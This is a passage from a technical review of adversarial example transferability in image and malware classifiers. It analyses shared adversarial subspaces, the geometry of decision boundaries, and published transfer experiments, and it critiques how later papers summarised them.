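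The random perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues drew from the spanned spaces transferred more often than the individual directions did. For the fully connected pair, they fooled the source model 99% of the time and the target 89%. For the convolutional pair, the rates were 80% and 63%. The weights used to mix the vectors could explain why the convolutional pair's rate on the target was 63% when only 15% of individual directions transferred. A mixture with random positive weights typically has a cosine of about 0.8 with the gradient, while each of 15 separate vectors has a cosine of only 0.26. Such mixtures are much like ordinary gradient attacks, so their success is weak evidence of how many separate directions two models share.

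Randomly flipping features did not increase the DREBIN networks' error rate, so chance cannot explain why 22 of the groups of features chosen for the source model also fooled the target model.

None of these experiments counted the target's own adversarial directions. The figure of 25 is therefore the number of the source's vectors that also worked on the target, not the size of the overlap between the two models' adversarial regions. A search that used both models' gradients might find more shared directions. The MNIST counts also have the clipping flaw that Paiton and colleagues identified.

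### Chance overlap between subspaces and cones

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect, which would help explain transfer. The argument fails for ordinary linear subspaces of this size. In n dimensions, randomly oriented subspaces with a and b dimensions share a + b − n dimensions if that number is positive, and only the zero vector otherwise. For example, two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line, but in four dimensions two randomly oriented planes through the origin meet only there.

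Two 44-dimensional subspaces have 88 dimensions in total, far fewer than the 784 of an MNIST image. They would have to overlap only if each had more than 392. The probability that they intersect by chance is therefore zero, just as it is for 15-dimensional subspaces. If the adversarial regions were flat subspaces of this size, any overlap would have to come from something the two models have in common.

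But adversarial regions are thick, and under the first-order approximation, the directions that reach a flat boundary within the budget form a wide cone around the gradient. Wide cones overlap much more easily than subspaces. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) measures the size of a convex cone by its statistical dimension, which equals the ordinary dimension for a linear subspace and is approximately n·sin²φ for a round cone in n dimensions whose edge makes an angle φ with its axis.

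A theorem shows that two randomly rotated cones in n-dimensional space almost certainly share a direction if their statistical dimensions add up to well over n, and almost certainly share none if the sum is well below n. The width of the uncertain range in between is proportional to √n.

A cone with k orthogonal adversarial directions has an edge at the angle whose cosine is 1/√k, so its statistical dimension is roughly n(1 − 1/k). For k = 44 and n = 784, this is about 765, so two such cones total about 1,530. This exceeds 1,036, the total at which the theorem guarantees an overlap with a probability of at least 99.9%. Chance overlap becomes likely once each model has somewhat more than 2 orthogonal adversarial directions.

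The same calculation gives a threshold of about 18 dimensions for a random flat subspace to meet one of these cones. This agrees with the n/k rule that follows from Godfrey and colleagues' scaling results.

Thickness therefore makes overlap likely even between unrelated classifiers. It also partly restores the argument about size, because a larger count means a wider cone and more overlap. But overlap guarantees only that some perturbation within the budget fools both models, and an attacker who knows only the source model may have no way to find it.

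### The most directions that can cross two flat boundaries

The counting lemma for one model extends to two. Suppose two flat boundaries lie at the same distance d from an input, and the unit normals n₁ and n₂ that point towards them are an angle θ apart. Any perturbation that crosses both boundaries has a component of at least d/cos(θ/2) along the compromise direction n₁ + n₂, which is why the shortest joint attack has that length. We can now apply the lemma to this direction as if it were the gradient of a single model with a boundary at distance d/cos(θ/2). The number of orthogonal perturbations of length at most ε that fool both models is therefore at most

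cos²(θ/2) · (ε/d)² = ((1 + cos θ)/2) · (ε/d)²

Apart from rounding, this maximum is achievable. The attacker builds the vectors around the compromise direction and keeps them all perpendicular to n₁ − n₂, so that each one makes equal progress towards both boundaries. (This requires at least one more input dimension than there are vectors.)

When the normals are the same, the two models share all their adversarial directions. They can share three quarters when the normals are 60 degrees apart, half at 90 degrees, and one quarter at 120 degrees. Two models with 44 directions each can therefore share 22 when their normals are perpendicular, even though one model's gradient gives no information about the other's. This case is realistic, since *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports nearly perpendicular gradients for large image classifiers.

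In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) derive a formula for any number of models with perpendicular gradients. They built a detector of AI-generated images from several networks, each using a different set of the image's spatial frequencies. The networks have no inputs in common, so their gradients are exactly perpendicular. According to the formula, n similar networks share 1/n of the directions that fool one of them, so two networks again share half.

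The formula is an equality in their lemma, but the proof establishes only an upper bound, and the two can differ when the networks are not equally vulnerable. Suppose one network has 44 adversarial directions and the other has 9, and both need the same increase in loss before the label changes. The formula then gives 13 shared directions, which is impossible because only 9 fool the second network at all. For perpendicular gradients, the correct relationship is

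1/k = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the separate counts, so the two networks share 7 directions after rounding down.

An l-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately. If no two networks' gradients share a coordinate, an attacker can therefore use the full budget against all n networks at once, and the number of adversarial directions the networks share does not fall as n grows. Hooda and colleagues assume this about the gradients but conclude that the number falls by a factor of n², because they divide the perturbation's effect among the networks in their proof.

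In their tests, the strongest attack fooled a single network on 93% of generated images and a four-network ensemble on 28%. The attacks queried the detector and had an l2 budget of 10. The reduction fits the prediction that ensembles have fewer adversarial directions, although the experiment did not count them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) counted them and found fewer in ensembles trained to have poorly aligned gradients.

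Reducing the number of shared directions gives only limited protection because that number grows with the square of the perturbation budget, so cutting it to a quarter has the same effect as halving the budget. On CIFAR-10, Hooda and colleagues' ensemble kept 63.5% accuracy against an l2 budget of 0.5, compared with 15.1% for the single network. With a budget of 5, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 8.2% and the single network's to 0.9%.

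### Vectors built from one gradient

The limit of 22 shared directions for perpendicular normals is not comparable to the 24.87 that Tramèr and colleagues measured, although the numbers are close. The limit applies to an attacker who knows both models' gradients and arranges the vectors around the compromise direction, while Tramèr and colleagues constructed their vectors from the source model's gradient alone.

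Suppose both models have flat boundaries and each has 44 orthogonal adversarial directions at a budget of 5, which puts both boundaries about 0.75 from the input. Each of the source's vectors moves the input 0.75 towards the source's boundary, just enough to reach it. That movement also brings the input 0.75·cos θ closer to the target's boundary, where θ is the angle between the normals of the two boundaries. The rest of the vector runs parallel to the source's boundary and can move the input towards or away from the target's boundary, depending on its orientation.

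If this orientation is random, the extra movement is typically about 0.18·sin θ in either direction. At θ = 60 degrees, the vector is 0.38 short of the target's boundary and the extra movement is typically only 0.15, so it rarely makes up the difference. The table compares the number of directions that can fool both models with the number of the source's 44 vectors expected to transfer.

| Angle between the normals | Most directions that can fool both | Source's vectors expected to transfer |
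|---|---|---|
| 0° | 44 | 44 |
| 30° | 41 | 5.6 |
| 60° | 33 | 0.3 |
| 90° | 22 | Less than 0.001 |

Two unrelated models would be close to the bottom row. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* gives a formula for the average size of the cosine between random directions, which is only about 0.03 in 784 dimensions. Such models would share about 22 directions, but an attacker who built 44 vectors from one model's gradient would almost never find one that fooled the other.

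The measured 24.87 is therefore much stronger evidence of common structure than the bound alone implies. Transfer succeeded for 56% of the source's vectors. If the normals were perpendicular, fewer than half would have transferred, however close the target's boundary was, because the vectors would move the input away from that boundary as often as towards it.

The measured share is also too high for two flat boundaries at equal distances unless their normals are almost identical. A closer target boundary would explain it. For example, if the target's boundary were at a distance of 0.5 and the normals were 45 degrees apart, about 27 of the 44 vectors would transfer. Curved boundaries could have a similar effect. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the counts alone, because closely aligned gradients or a more fragile target can produce the same number of transferred vectors.

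### Other evidence of shared structure

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* compares attacks on pixels with attacks on internal features, using ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Each was trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy. Attacks on pixels transferred between the networks, but attacks on internal features rarely did, even when the researchers used more networks to compute them. The few that transferred were attacks on the first layer, perhaps because the networks' features had diverged less there.

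The paper's example of rotated features would predict this, because separately trained networks receive the same pixels but can arrange their internal features differently.

Attacks can transfer without a large number of shared directions. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) studied classifiers that receive three-dimensional shapes as sets of points. Its attack uses three directions by default, and the paper concludes that effective transfer requires a compact set of well-aligned directions rather than a space with many dimensions. The task is very different from digit classification, but the result suggests that alignment can matter more than the number of dimensions.

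Researchers can also compare two models' sensitive directions without testing individual perturbations. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly a model's predicted probabilities change as the input moves in each direction. It takes the k most sensitive directions of each model and calculates the principal angles between the two subspaces they span. The average squared cosine of these angles is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces it averages k/n, where n is the input dimension.

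This measure has a clear chance baseline and does not depend on how an attack builds its vectors. But it cannot replace the count of 44, because the matrix for a ten-digit classifier has at most nine sensitive directions at any one input. It also does not account for distance to the boundary, so two models could have the same sensitive directions and still require perturbations of very different sizes to fool them.

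### What the figure of 25 can support

Later descriptions of the experiment differ on whether the adversarial space is large. Tramèr and colleagues call 25 dimensions large. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), reports that only about 50 directions were adversarial and calls this comparatively small. Both descriptions are defensible, since 44 directions are only 6% of the 784 dimensions but also correspond to a cone that extends 81 degrees from the gradient.

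Some summaries overstate the results. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a large percentage of the orthogonal directions as transferable, which is true of the fully connected networks but not of the convolutional ones. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) says the shared subspace consists of vectors highly aligned with the gradient, but when there are 44 vectors, each has a cosine of only about 0.15 with the gradient.

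In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose how organisations should test their models' security. As part of their case that no one can test a model against every transferred attack, they cite a subspace of about 25 dimensions and repeat the argument that larger subspaces are more likely to intersect. They don't mention the dataset, the budget or the pair of networks behind the figure.

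The figure of 25 does little to support that conclusion, which may well be right, because the number of orthogonal perturbations around one image does not determine how many tests a model needs. If adversarial examples lay in a known 25-dimensional subspace, searching it would be much easier than searching all 784 dimensions.

Cox and Bunzel recommend testing with several surrogate models, some similar to the target and some dissimilar. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs. Ideally, they would choose surrogates whose adversarial subspaces do not overlap, but thick adversarial regions make these hard to find. If two flat boundaries are equally distant and each model has 44 adversarial directions, the models share at least one unless their normals are more than about 163 degrees apart. Dissimilar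 surrogates can still be useful, because attacks built from different gradients can expose different weaknesses in the target.

The figure of 25 is good evidence that two fully connected MNIST networks shared many adversarial directions at an l2 budget of 5. It is not the dimension of adversarial examples in general, because the convolutional networks shared only about two directions at the same budget, and a different budget would change both counts.

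## The distance between two models' decision boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also directly measured the distance between two models' boundaries, because counts of shared directions don't show it. They measured along straight lines that start at a test input, since nobody can map a whole boundary in 784 dimensions.

### Distances along a line

Let x be an input and d a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of the line. The minimum distance is how far x must move in that direction before model f changes its label:

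MinDist(f, x, d) = the smallest ε > 0 for which f(x + ε·d) ≠ f(x)

The inter-boundary distance between two models is the absolute difference between their minimum distances:

InterDist(f₁, f₂, x, d) = |MinDist(f₁, x, d) − MinDist(f₂, x, d)|

If one model changes its label for an image of a 3 after a move of 2.0 and another after a move of 2.3, their inter-boundary distance is 0.3. Because this distance is an absolute value, it doesn't show which boundary comes first.

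The names "minimum distance" and "inter-boundary distance" can mislead, because both distances are measured only along the chosen line. A shorter route to the boundary usually exists in another direction, and the inter-boundary distance can differ from the gap between the two surfaces. Suppose one boundary is vertical and lies 1 to the right of an input, and another is horizontal and lies 1 above it. The diagonal line up and to the right crosses both boundaries 1.41 from the input, so the inter-boundary distance is zero even though the boundaries are perpendicular. The horizontal line never crosses the second boundary, so the inter-boundary distance along it has no finite value. An average over many inputs therefore needs a rule for lines along which one model's label never changes.

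### Towards another digit, an adversarial example or noise

Each line runs from x towards another point x′, so its direction is d = (x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖. Tramèr and colleagues chose x′ in three ways.

The legitimate direction points from an input x to x′, the nearest test input with a different true label, such as the 8 that most resembles a given 3. If two models label both digits correctly, each model's boundary must cross the line between the digits. Accuracy alone therefore limits how far apart the boundaries can be in this direction.

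In the adversarial direction, x′ is an adversarial example computed on the source model. Only the source model is certain to change its label between x and x′, so a small inter-boundary distance in this direction is more informative about transfer.

The random direction points from x to x′, an input drawn uniformly from all possible inputs that the source labels differently from x. For MNIST, x′ is an image of pure noise, about 16 away from a typical digit. These directions vary less than the name suggests, because most pixels in a digit are fully black or fully white and the noise moves nearly all of them towards grey. Two such directions from the same digit are typically only about 41 degrees apart, whereas two directions chosen at random in 784 dimensions are almost perpendicular.

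### Measurements on digits and malware

Tramèr and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, an SVM and a fully connected neural network on both MNIST and DREBIN. They used each model in turn as the source and every kind of model as a target. For logistic regression and the network, they found the adversarial direction with the one-step l2 attack and a budget of 5. For the SVM, they used a method from Papernot and colleagues' earlier transfer experiments.

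To find a minimum distance, they moved the input along the line in steps of 0.05 until the label changed. A boundary at 1.64 takes 33 steps to find. Each distance can be up to 0.05 too large, and the search can miss a region of wrong labels narrower than one step. They then averaged the distances over the whole test set.

On DREBIN, the features can take fractional values, because a rounded feature flips only when it passes the halfway point, which would make the distances too coarse. The lines therefore pass through points that match no real app, such as one with 0.3 of a permission. The results describe the classifiers' boundaries but not attacks anyone could carry out.

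For most pairs of models and most directions, the source's boundary was closer to the target's boundary than to the input. With logistic regression as the source on MNIST, for example, the boundary in the legitimate direction was about 4 from the input on average, but less than 1 from the other models' boundaries. The pattern also held on DREBIN and when Tramèr and colleagues measured distances in the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all features. Boundaries were nearest to the input in adversarial directions and farthest in random ones, which fits the weak effect of random noise.

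Tramèr and colleagues conclude that boundaries are close in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Accuracy partly forces the result in the legitimate direction, and the random lines all lead roughly towards grey. It is still surprising that logistic regression and a network changed their labels at similar places along these lines, because logistic regression can only draw a flat boundary between two digits, while a network can bend its boundary almost anywhere.

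The SVM was an exception, because the inter-boundary distances in adversarial directions were much larger when it was the source model. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was due to their implementation, which trained a separate classifier to distinguish each digit from the other nine ("one-vs-rest") and so made finding an adversarial direction a different optimisation problem. They may be right, but the result is also consistent with experiments by Papernot and colleagues and by Charles and colleagues, in which neural networks resisted most adversarial examples made for SVMs.

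### When a perturbation must transfer

Suppose the source's boundary lies at distance m₁ along a line, and the inter-boundary distance is D. The target's boundary then lies at either m₁ + D or m₁ − D. A perturbation of length ε along the line has passed both boundaries if

ε > m₁ + D

If neither model's label switches back further along the line, both models are now wrong, so the perturbation transfers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because if the target's boundary comes first, every perturbation along the line that fools the source also fools the target.

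Tramèr and colleagues applied this reasoning to adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed inputs with their correct labels. The source was an ordinary MNIST network, with an average minimum distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction. The average inter-boundary distance was 0.32 when the target was also an ordinary network, and 0.63 when the target was adversarially trained. Adding the source's 1.64 gives 1.96 and 2.27, both far below the budget of 5. The attack could therefore go far enough past the source's boundary to fool even the adversarially trained target.

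A smaller budget changes the outcome. The table shows what happens to an input with exactly these average distances.

| Length of perturbation | Source | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Fooled | Fooled only if its boundary comes first | Fooled only if its boundary comes first |
| 2.1 | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled only if its boundary comes first |
| 5 | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled |

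A perturbation of size 1.8 passes the source's boundary by 0.16, which is less than either inter-boundary distance. Whether it transfers depends on which boundary it reaches first, and the inter-boundary distance doesn't show this order because it is an absolute value. A budget of 5 is about three times the source's minimum distance, so it hides differences between targets that would matter to an attacker with a smaller budget.

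Tramèr and colleagues write that a perturbation needs to be only slightly larger than the minimum to transfer. By their averages, it needs to be about 20% longer for the ordinary target and 38% longer for the trained one. The real perturbations may have been shorter than 5, because clipping pixel values to the valid range can only reduce a change. If clipping removed half of a perturbation's squared length, its length would still be about 3.5, enough to pass both boundaries on an average input.

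A classifier's label sometimes switches back to the correct one as a step in an attack's direction gets longer. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs perturbed with the fast gradient sign method. Around the 13th pass through the training data, the network suddenly lost its resistance to stronger attacks. Before that point, longer steps in the attack's direction caused more errors. Afterwards, a step of about 20% of the full length caused the most errors, and accuracy rose again as the step grew.

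Training tested the network only at the end of each step, so the network could learn the right label there and still mislabel inputs in a band closer to the image. A perturbation can then fail to transfer because it is too long and ends beyond that band.

### What averages and single lines leave out

Comparing 2.27 with 5 overstates how much transfer the averages guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs for which a non-negative quantity reaches some value is at most its average divided by that value. For the adversarially trained target, m₁ + D averages 2.27, so it can reach 5 for at most 45% of inputs. If the perturbations have their full length and no label switches back, at least 54% of them must transfer to this target, and at least 60% to the ordinary one. With a budget of 2.27 or less, the average doesn't guarantee that any perturbations transfer to the adversarially trained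 target.

Actual transfer rates can be much higher than these minimums, such as the 95% for the one-step attack between two fully connected MNIST networks. But a small average distance between boundaries doesn't rule out failures on individual inputs. For example, ten inputs could all lie 1.64 from the source's boundary, with an inter-boundary distance of 0.2 for nine of them and 4.5 for the tenth. The average would be 0.63, as in the experiment. If the target's boundary is the farther one for the tenth input, it lies 6.14 away, and a perturbation of length 5 doesn't reach it.

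Measuring along a single line also gives little information about the rest of the boundary. Suppose both boundaries are flat, and the source's is 1.64 from an input along the shortest route. If the inter-boundary distance along that line is 0.32, the target's boundary could be parallel to the source's and 1.96 from the input. It could also be just as close to the input as the source's but tilted by 33 degrees relative to it.

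These cases differ for an attacker who knows both models. If the boundaries are parallel, no perturbation shorter than 1.96 fools both models. If one boundary is tilted, a perturbation of length 1.71 in a direction between the two normals reaches both boundaries. With a budget of 1.8, the attacker can therefore fool both models in the tilted case but not in the parallel one, although the measurement along the source's direction is the same in both cases.

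Telling the cases apart requires measuring the orientation of the boundaries. At a boundary point, the gradient of the difference between the two class scores is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the boundary's orientation there. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports that different models' gradients are more alike at boundary points than at the original inputs. Its method averages gradients from several boundary points to build attacks that transfer better.

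### Adversarial training in 2017 and later

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the small increase in inter-boundary distance that adversarial training leaves the boundary roughly where it was. In their view, it mainly damages the gradients that an attacker uses, an effect called gradient masking. An attack computed on an ordinary network does not use these gradients, so it still works against the adversarially trained model.

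The increase from 0.32 to 0.63 could mean that the target's boundary moved either away from the inputs or towards them, and Tramèr and colleagues measured the boundary only along directions that suited the source. More importantly, the conclusion is now of historical interest because it concerned an early form of adversarial training.

Later in 2017, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained why training on one-step perturbations had left sharp bends in the loss of an Inception v3 network. With these bends, the one-step attack produces only weak perturbations, which reduces the training loss just as real robustness would. The average cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02 for the adversarially trained network and 0.13 for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network also had larger gradients, so a flat loss can't explain why the one-step attack was weak.

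The weakness appeared when attacks were transferred from another model. One-step perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v4 gave the trained network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed on the trained network itself at the same budget. An attacker without access to the trained network therefore did better than one who followed its gradient for a single step.

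Training on stronger, multi-step attacks makes this shortcut much harder to exploit. It also moves the boundary away from the inputs, as Paiton and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

### Predicting whether one example transfers

Even with an accurate average distance between two models' boundaries, an attacker cannot tell whether a particular example will transfer. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that transfer depends on a single point and the target's boundary. An adversarial example x′ made from x transfers if the target's boundary separates x′ from x, and fails otherwise. The similarity of the two models' boundaries elsewhere does not affect that example.

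Katzir and Elovici also review two objections to explaining transfer by boundary similarity. Models often give different wrong labels to the same adversarial example, which would be surprising if their boundaries matched. Transfer rates also change when the source and target swap roles, whereas similarity should be the same in both directions.

The inter-boundary distance can account for the second objection. Along a fixed line, the distance is the same whichever model is the source, but swapping the models changes the line because the attack then follows the other model's gradient. Even on the same line, the order of the boundaries matters. If the source's boundary lies at 2.0 and the target's at 2.3, a perturbation of 2.1 fools the source but not the target. If the roles are reversed, any perturbation large enough to fool the new source also crosses the new target's boundary.

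Katzir and Elovici's argument nearly restates what transfer means, so it can't explain why two models' boundaries are often close. It is persuasive because of their experiments, which tested whether an attacker could predict if a single adversarial example would transfer. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST as the source, and 100 target networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test digits.

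The average example fooled only 8% of the targets. Examples made from the same digit had similar success rates, with an average standard deviation of 0.02, against 0.18 over all the examples. The choice of digit therefore mattered more than the choice of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with 100 photographs and larger networks, the average success rate was 36%, and success rates varied much more among examples made from the same photograph than they had among examples made from the same digit.

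The networks' boundaries may have been close together despite the low rates. Katzir and Elovici adapted an attack called HopSkipJump, which moves along the source's boundary and leaves each example very close to it. The perturbation is barely longer than the source's minimum distance, so it transfers only if the target's boundary is at about the same distance or nearer. The attack also searches for places where the source's boundary is unusually close to the input, and other networks' boundaries are probably farther away there. Longer perturbations in the same directions might have transferred much more often, as they did for Szegedy and colleagues.

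Other results are harder to explain by perturbation length. Katzir and Elovici repeated the CIFAR-10 attack from a second source network with the same design and training data. Matching examples from the two sources had the same outcome 80% of the time, but mostly because both failed. Among pairs in which at least one example fooled at least one target, the outcomes agreed only 27% of the time.

They also tested the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The examples fooled the forests 74% of the time, about nine times as often as they fooled networks of the source's own design. Success against the networks correlated only weakly with success against the forests (0.24). A network's boundary is presumably more similar to another network's than to a random forest's, so overall similarity predicted transfer poorly here. How easily the target changes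 its label may have mattered more.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker without access to the target's parameters can't reliably predict whether a given example will transfer. They therefore think that when failure would have serious consequences for the attacker, the threat is much smaller than people believe. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for instance, would not accept an 80% chance of success. The argument is reasonable for attackers who need near certainty and get one attempt, but the experiments overstate the difficulty for attackers who can use perturbations longer than the minimum.

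Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a similar dependence on the budget with an attack that isn't designed to stop at the boundary. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the successful examples on four more networks that differed only in their starting weights. At small budgets, a sizeable share of the examples barely changed the other networks' average output, but above a certain budget most changed it substantially. The longer perturbation may not be the whole reason, because a larger budget can also change the attack's direction, whereas the transfer condition applies to a fixed line.

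An attacker can also improve the odds by choosing among examples, though they can't be certain of success without access to the target. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) make adversarial examples on one surrogate model, test them on several others, and rank them by how likely they are to fool an unknown model. In their experiments on photographs, X-rays and road signs, the highest-ranked examples succeeded far more often than randomly chosen ones, and in many cases nearly as often as the best possible choice. An example that lies beyond several models' boundaries probably lies beyond the target's too, so the similarity between boundaries is useful for choosing an attack.

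## Boundary similarity in large image classifiers and the effect of training

A typical ImageNet classifier takes about 150,000 input values and chooses among 1,000 labels, compared with 784 values and ten labels for MNIST. With so many more input dimensions, large networks could each be vulnerable in different directions, and the close boundaries that Tramèr and colleagues measured might be specific to small models.

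### Five ImageNet networks in 2016

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared five convolutional networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet, with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They used 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For every pair of networks, they computed the cosine between the two loss gradients at each photograph. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular.

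These cosines are still larger than chance would produce. Two random directions in 150,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, positive as often as negative. An average over 100 photographs should therefore be very close to zero, but every pair of networks had a positive average.

Larger perturbations transferred better. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured size as the root-mean-square change in pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. Perturbations of about 1.2 to 1.6 always fooled the network used to generate them, but the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of the altered photographs correctly. At a size of about 23, the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%, whereas random noise of the same size left their accuracy between 67% and 86%.

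Researchers mapped the decision boundaries of five networks on a plane in the space of possible images, passing through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other a random perpendicular direction. They recorded each network's label at points across the plane. For every network, a closed curve around the photograph enclosed the region with the correct label, and the five curves lined up well. The curves were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

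Beyond the curves, the networks no longer agreed on labels, and even the three ResNets differed. The plane contained 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels, depending on the network, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong label will usually not find it there. When Liu, Chen and colleagues made perturbations that produced a chosen wrong label on one network, at most 4% produced the same label on another.

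When two networks both mislabelled an adversarial image made using VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label between 13% and 40% of the time. This is far more often than expected by chance, since there are 999 possible wrong labels.

### How boundaries can line up when gradients do not

Flat boundaries could not produce both the plot and the cosines. Suppose VGG-16's boundary and another network's boundary both lie at distance 1 from the photograph, and the cosine between their normals is 0.02. A move along VGG-16's gradient would reach VGG-16's boundary at distance 1 and the other network's at distance 50, so the two would be far apart on the plot. Flat boundaries also cannot form closed curves. A move directly against the gradient would never reach one, yet the networks changed their labels in that direction too.

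These results probably don't conflict, because the gradient describes only the photograph's immediate surroundings and the curves lie farther out. VGG-16's plot, unlike those of the other four networks, had a small hole inside the region with the correct label, where the network was already wrong. A short perturbation that ends in the hole fools only VGG-16, while a longer one that leaves the whole region can fool all five. Liu, Chen and colleagues say this partly explains why their small perturbations did not transfer.

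A single plane through one photograph is weak evidence about decision boundaries in a space of 150,000 dimensions. But the explanation fits the finding in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* that different models' gradients are more similar at boundary points than at the original inputs.

Even with flat boundaries and a small cosine, a large enough perturbation can transfer. With a cosine of 0.02, a perturbation of size 23 moves the input 0.46 towards the target's boundary. Many of the boundaries may have been that close. The perturbations of about 1.2 to 1.6 give only an upper limit on the distance, because the attack that found them did not try to minimise their length. High transfer at a size of 23 is therefore weak evidence that two networks are fragile in similar directions.

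Perturbations computed on several networks at once give better evidence. When Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked four networks together, the perturbations fooled the fifth on at least 94% of photographs at a size of only about 17. The small positive cosines may explain part of this. If four gradients are nearly perpendicular to one another and each has a cosine of 0.02 with the fifth, their average has a cosine of about 0.04 with it, because averaging weakens the parts specific to each network more than the part they share.

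### Do networks learn the same regions twice?

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared decision regions on planes that each pass through three real images. They found that changing a network's architecture visibly changed its regions. They also report that very narrow and very wide networks reproduced their boundaries well and had relatively few regions.

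When the three images belong to different classes, two networks will agree on some of the plane through them simply because both are accurate. The same was true of Tramèr and colleagues' measurements in the direction of the nearest digit of another class. An adversarial perturbation also almost always leads out of the plane, so two networks could divide the plane identically and still be vulnerable to perturbations in different directions.

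### Transfer as a measure of similarity

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned the question around and used transfer itself to measure how similar two networks are. They compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. For each pair, they perturbed 5,000 photographs with repeated gradient steps and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. Their score is

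S(A, B) = ln[½ · (T_AB + T_BA)]

where T_AB is the percentage of photographs on which perturbations made for A fool B, counted on those that both networks label correctly without an attack. A small minimum value keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. The score is at most ln 100, or 4.6, and it is the same whichever network comes first.

The table gives the average scores and the corresponding percentages. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-S is a transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others.

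| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as how images are varied | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 architectures the average was 2.73, or about 15%. Networks of the same design trained from different starting weights therefore shared most of their weaknesses, while networks of different designs shared far fewer.

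To find out which parts of the design mattered, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict similarity scores from the differences between networks' components. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer) contributed most. The design of the first layer mattered about as much as the choice of activation function or the presence of attention layers. Some changes intended to improve efficiency, such as depth-wise convolution, mattered little.

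Hwang and colleagues' score is better understood as a count of how often the target's boundary lies within the budget along the source's attack, although they argue that it approximates the difference between two decision boundaries. A fragile target therefore receives a high score even if its boundary is much closer to the input than the source's. The score also cannot explain transfer, because saying that attacks transfer between similar networks is circular when transfer defines similarity. The study's contribution is a list of the design choices that are associated with high transfer.

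The score is weakly related to the networks' ordinary behaviour. Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of all 2,346 possible pairs of networks, and pairs with more transfer gained less accuracy. The correlation was −0.32, so transfer accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the gain. In a smaller test with eight networks, neither Tramèr and colleagues' inter-boundary distance nor Somepalli and colleagues' measure predicted the gain. The inter-boundary distance was also hard to compute on networks of this size because the search for the boundary often failed to converge.

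Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, avoided the circularity by measuring similarity without attacks. They compared 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment, the score that Cox and Bunzel recommend for choosing surrogates. They tested 14 attacks, and none had transfer success that correlated consistently with similarity across the networks.

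A decision tree given the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network predicted success for some attacks, with a reported accuracy of over 90%. But those attacks had nearly the same success rate on every network, typically 92% to 94% with a standard deviation of 3 points, so guessing the average would also have come close.

DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest possible perturbation, had a surprisingly high success rate of 92% after transfer, while the attacks' average success rate on their own source networks was only 87%. Minimal perturbations usually transfer badly, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST and Liu, Chen and colleagues found on ImageNet. Something in the set-up other than shared weaknesses may have caused many of the errors. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence against a link between similarity and transfer, but it also doesn't support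 using the score to choose surrogates.

Klause and Bunzel found a clearer pattern among the target models. Averaged over all attacks, transferred examples fooled the large RegNet_X_32GF 87% of the time and the small SqueezeNet1_1 68%. A transfer rate can depend as much on how easily the target changes its label as on how closely the target resembles the source, so the rate alone can't separate the two effects.

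### Transfer at a small budget

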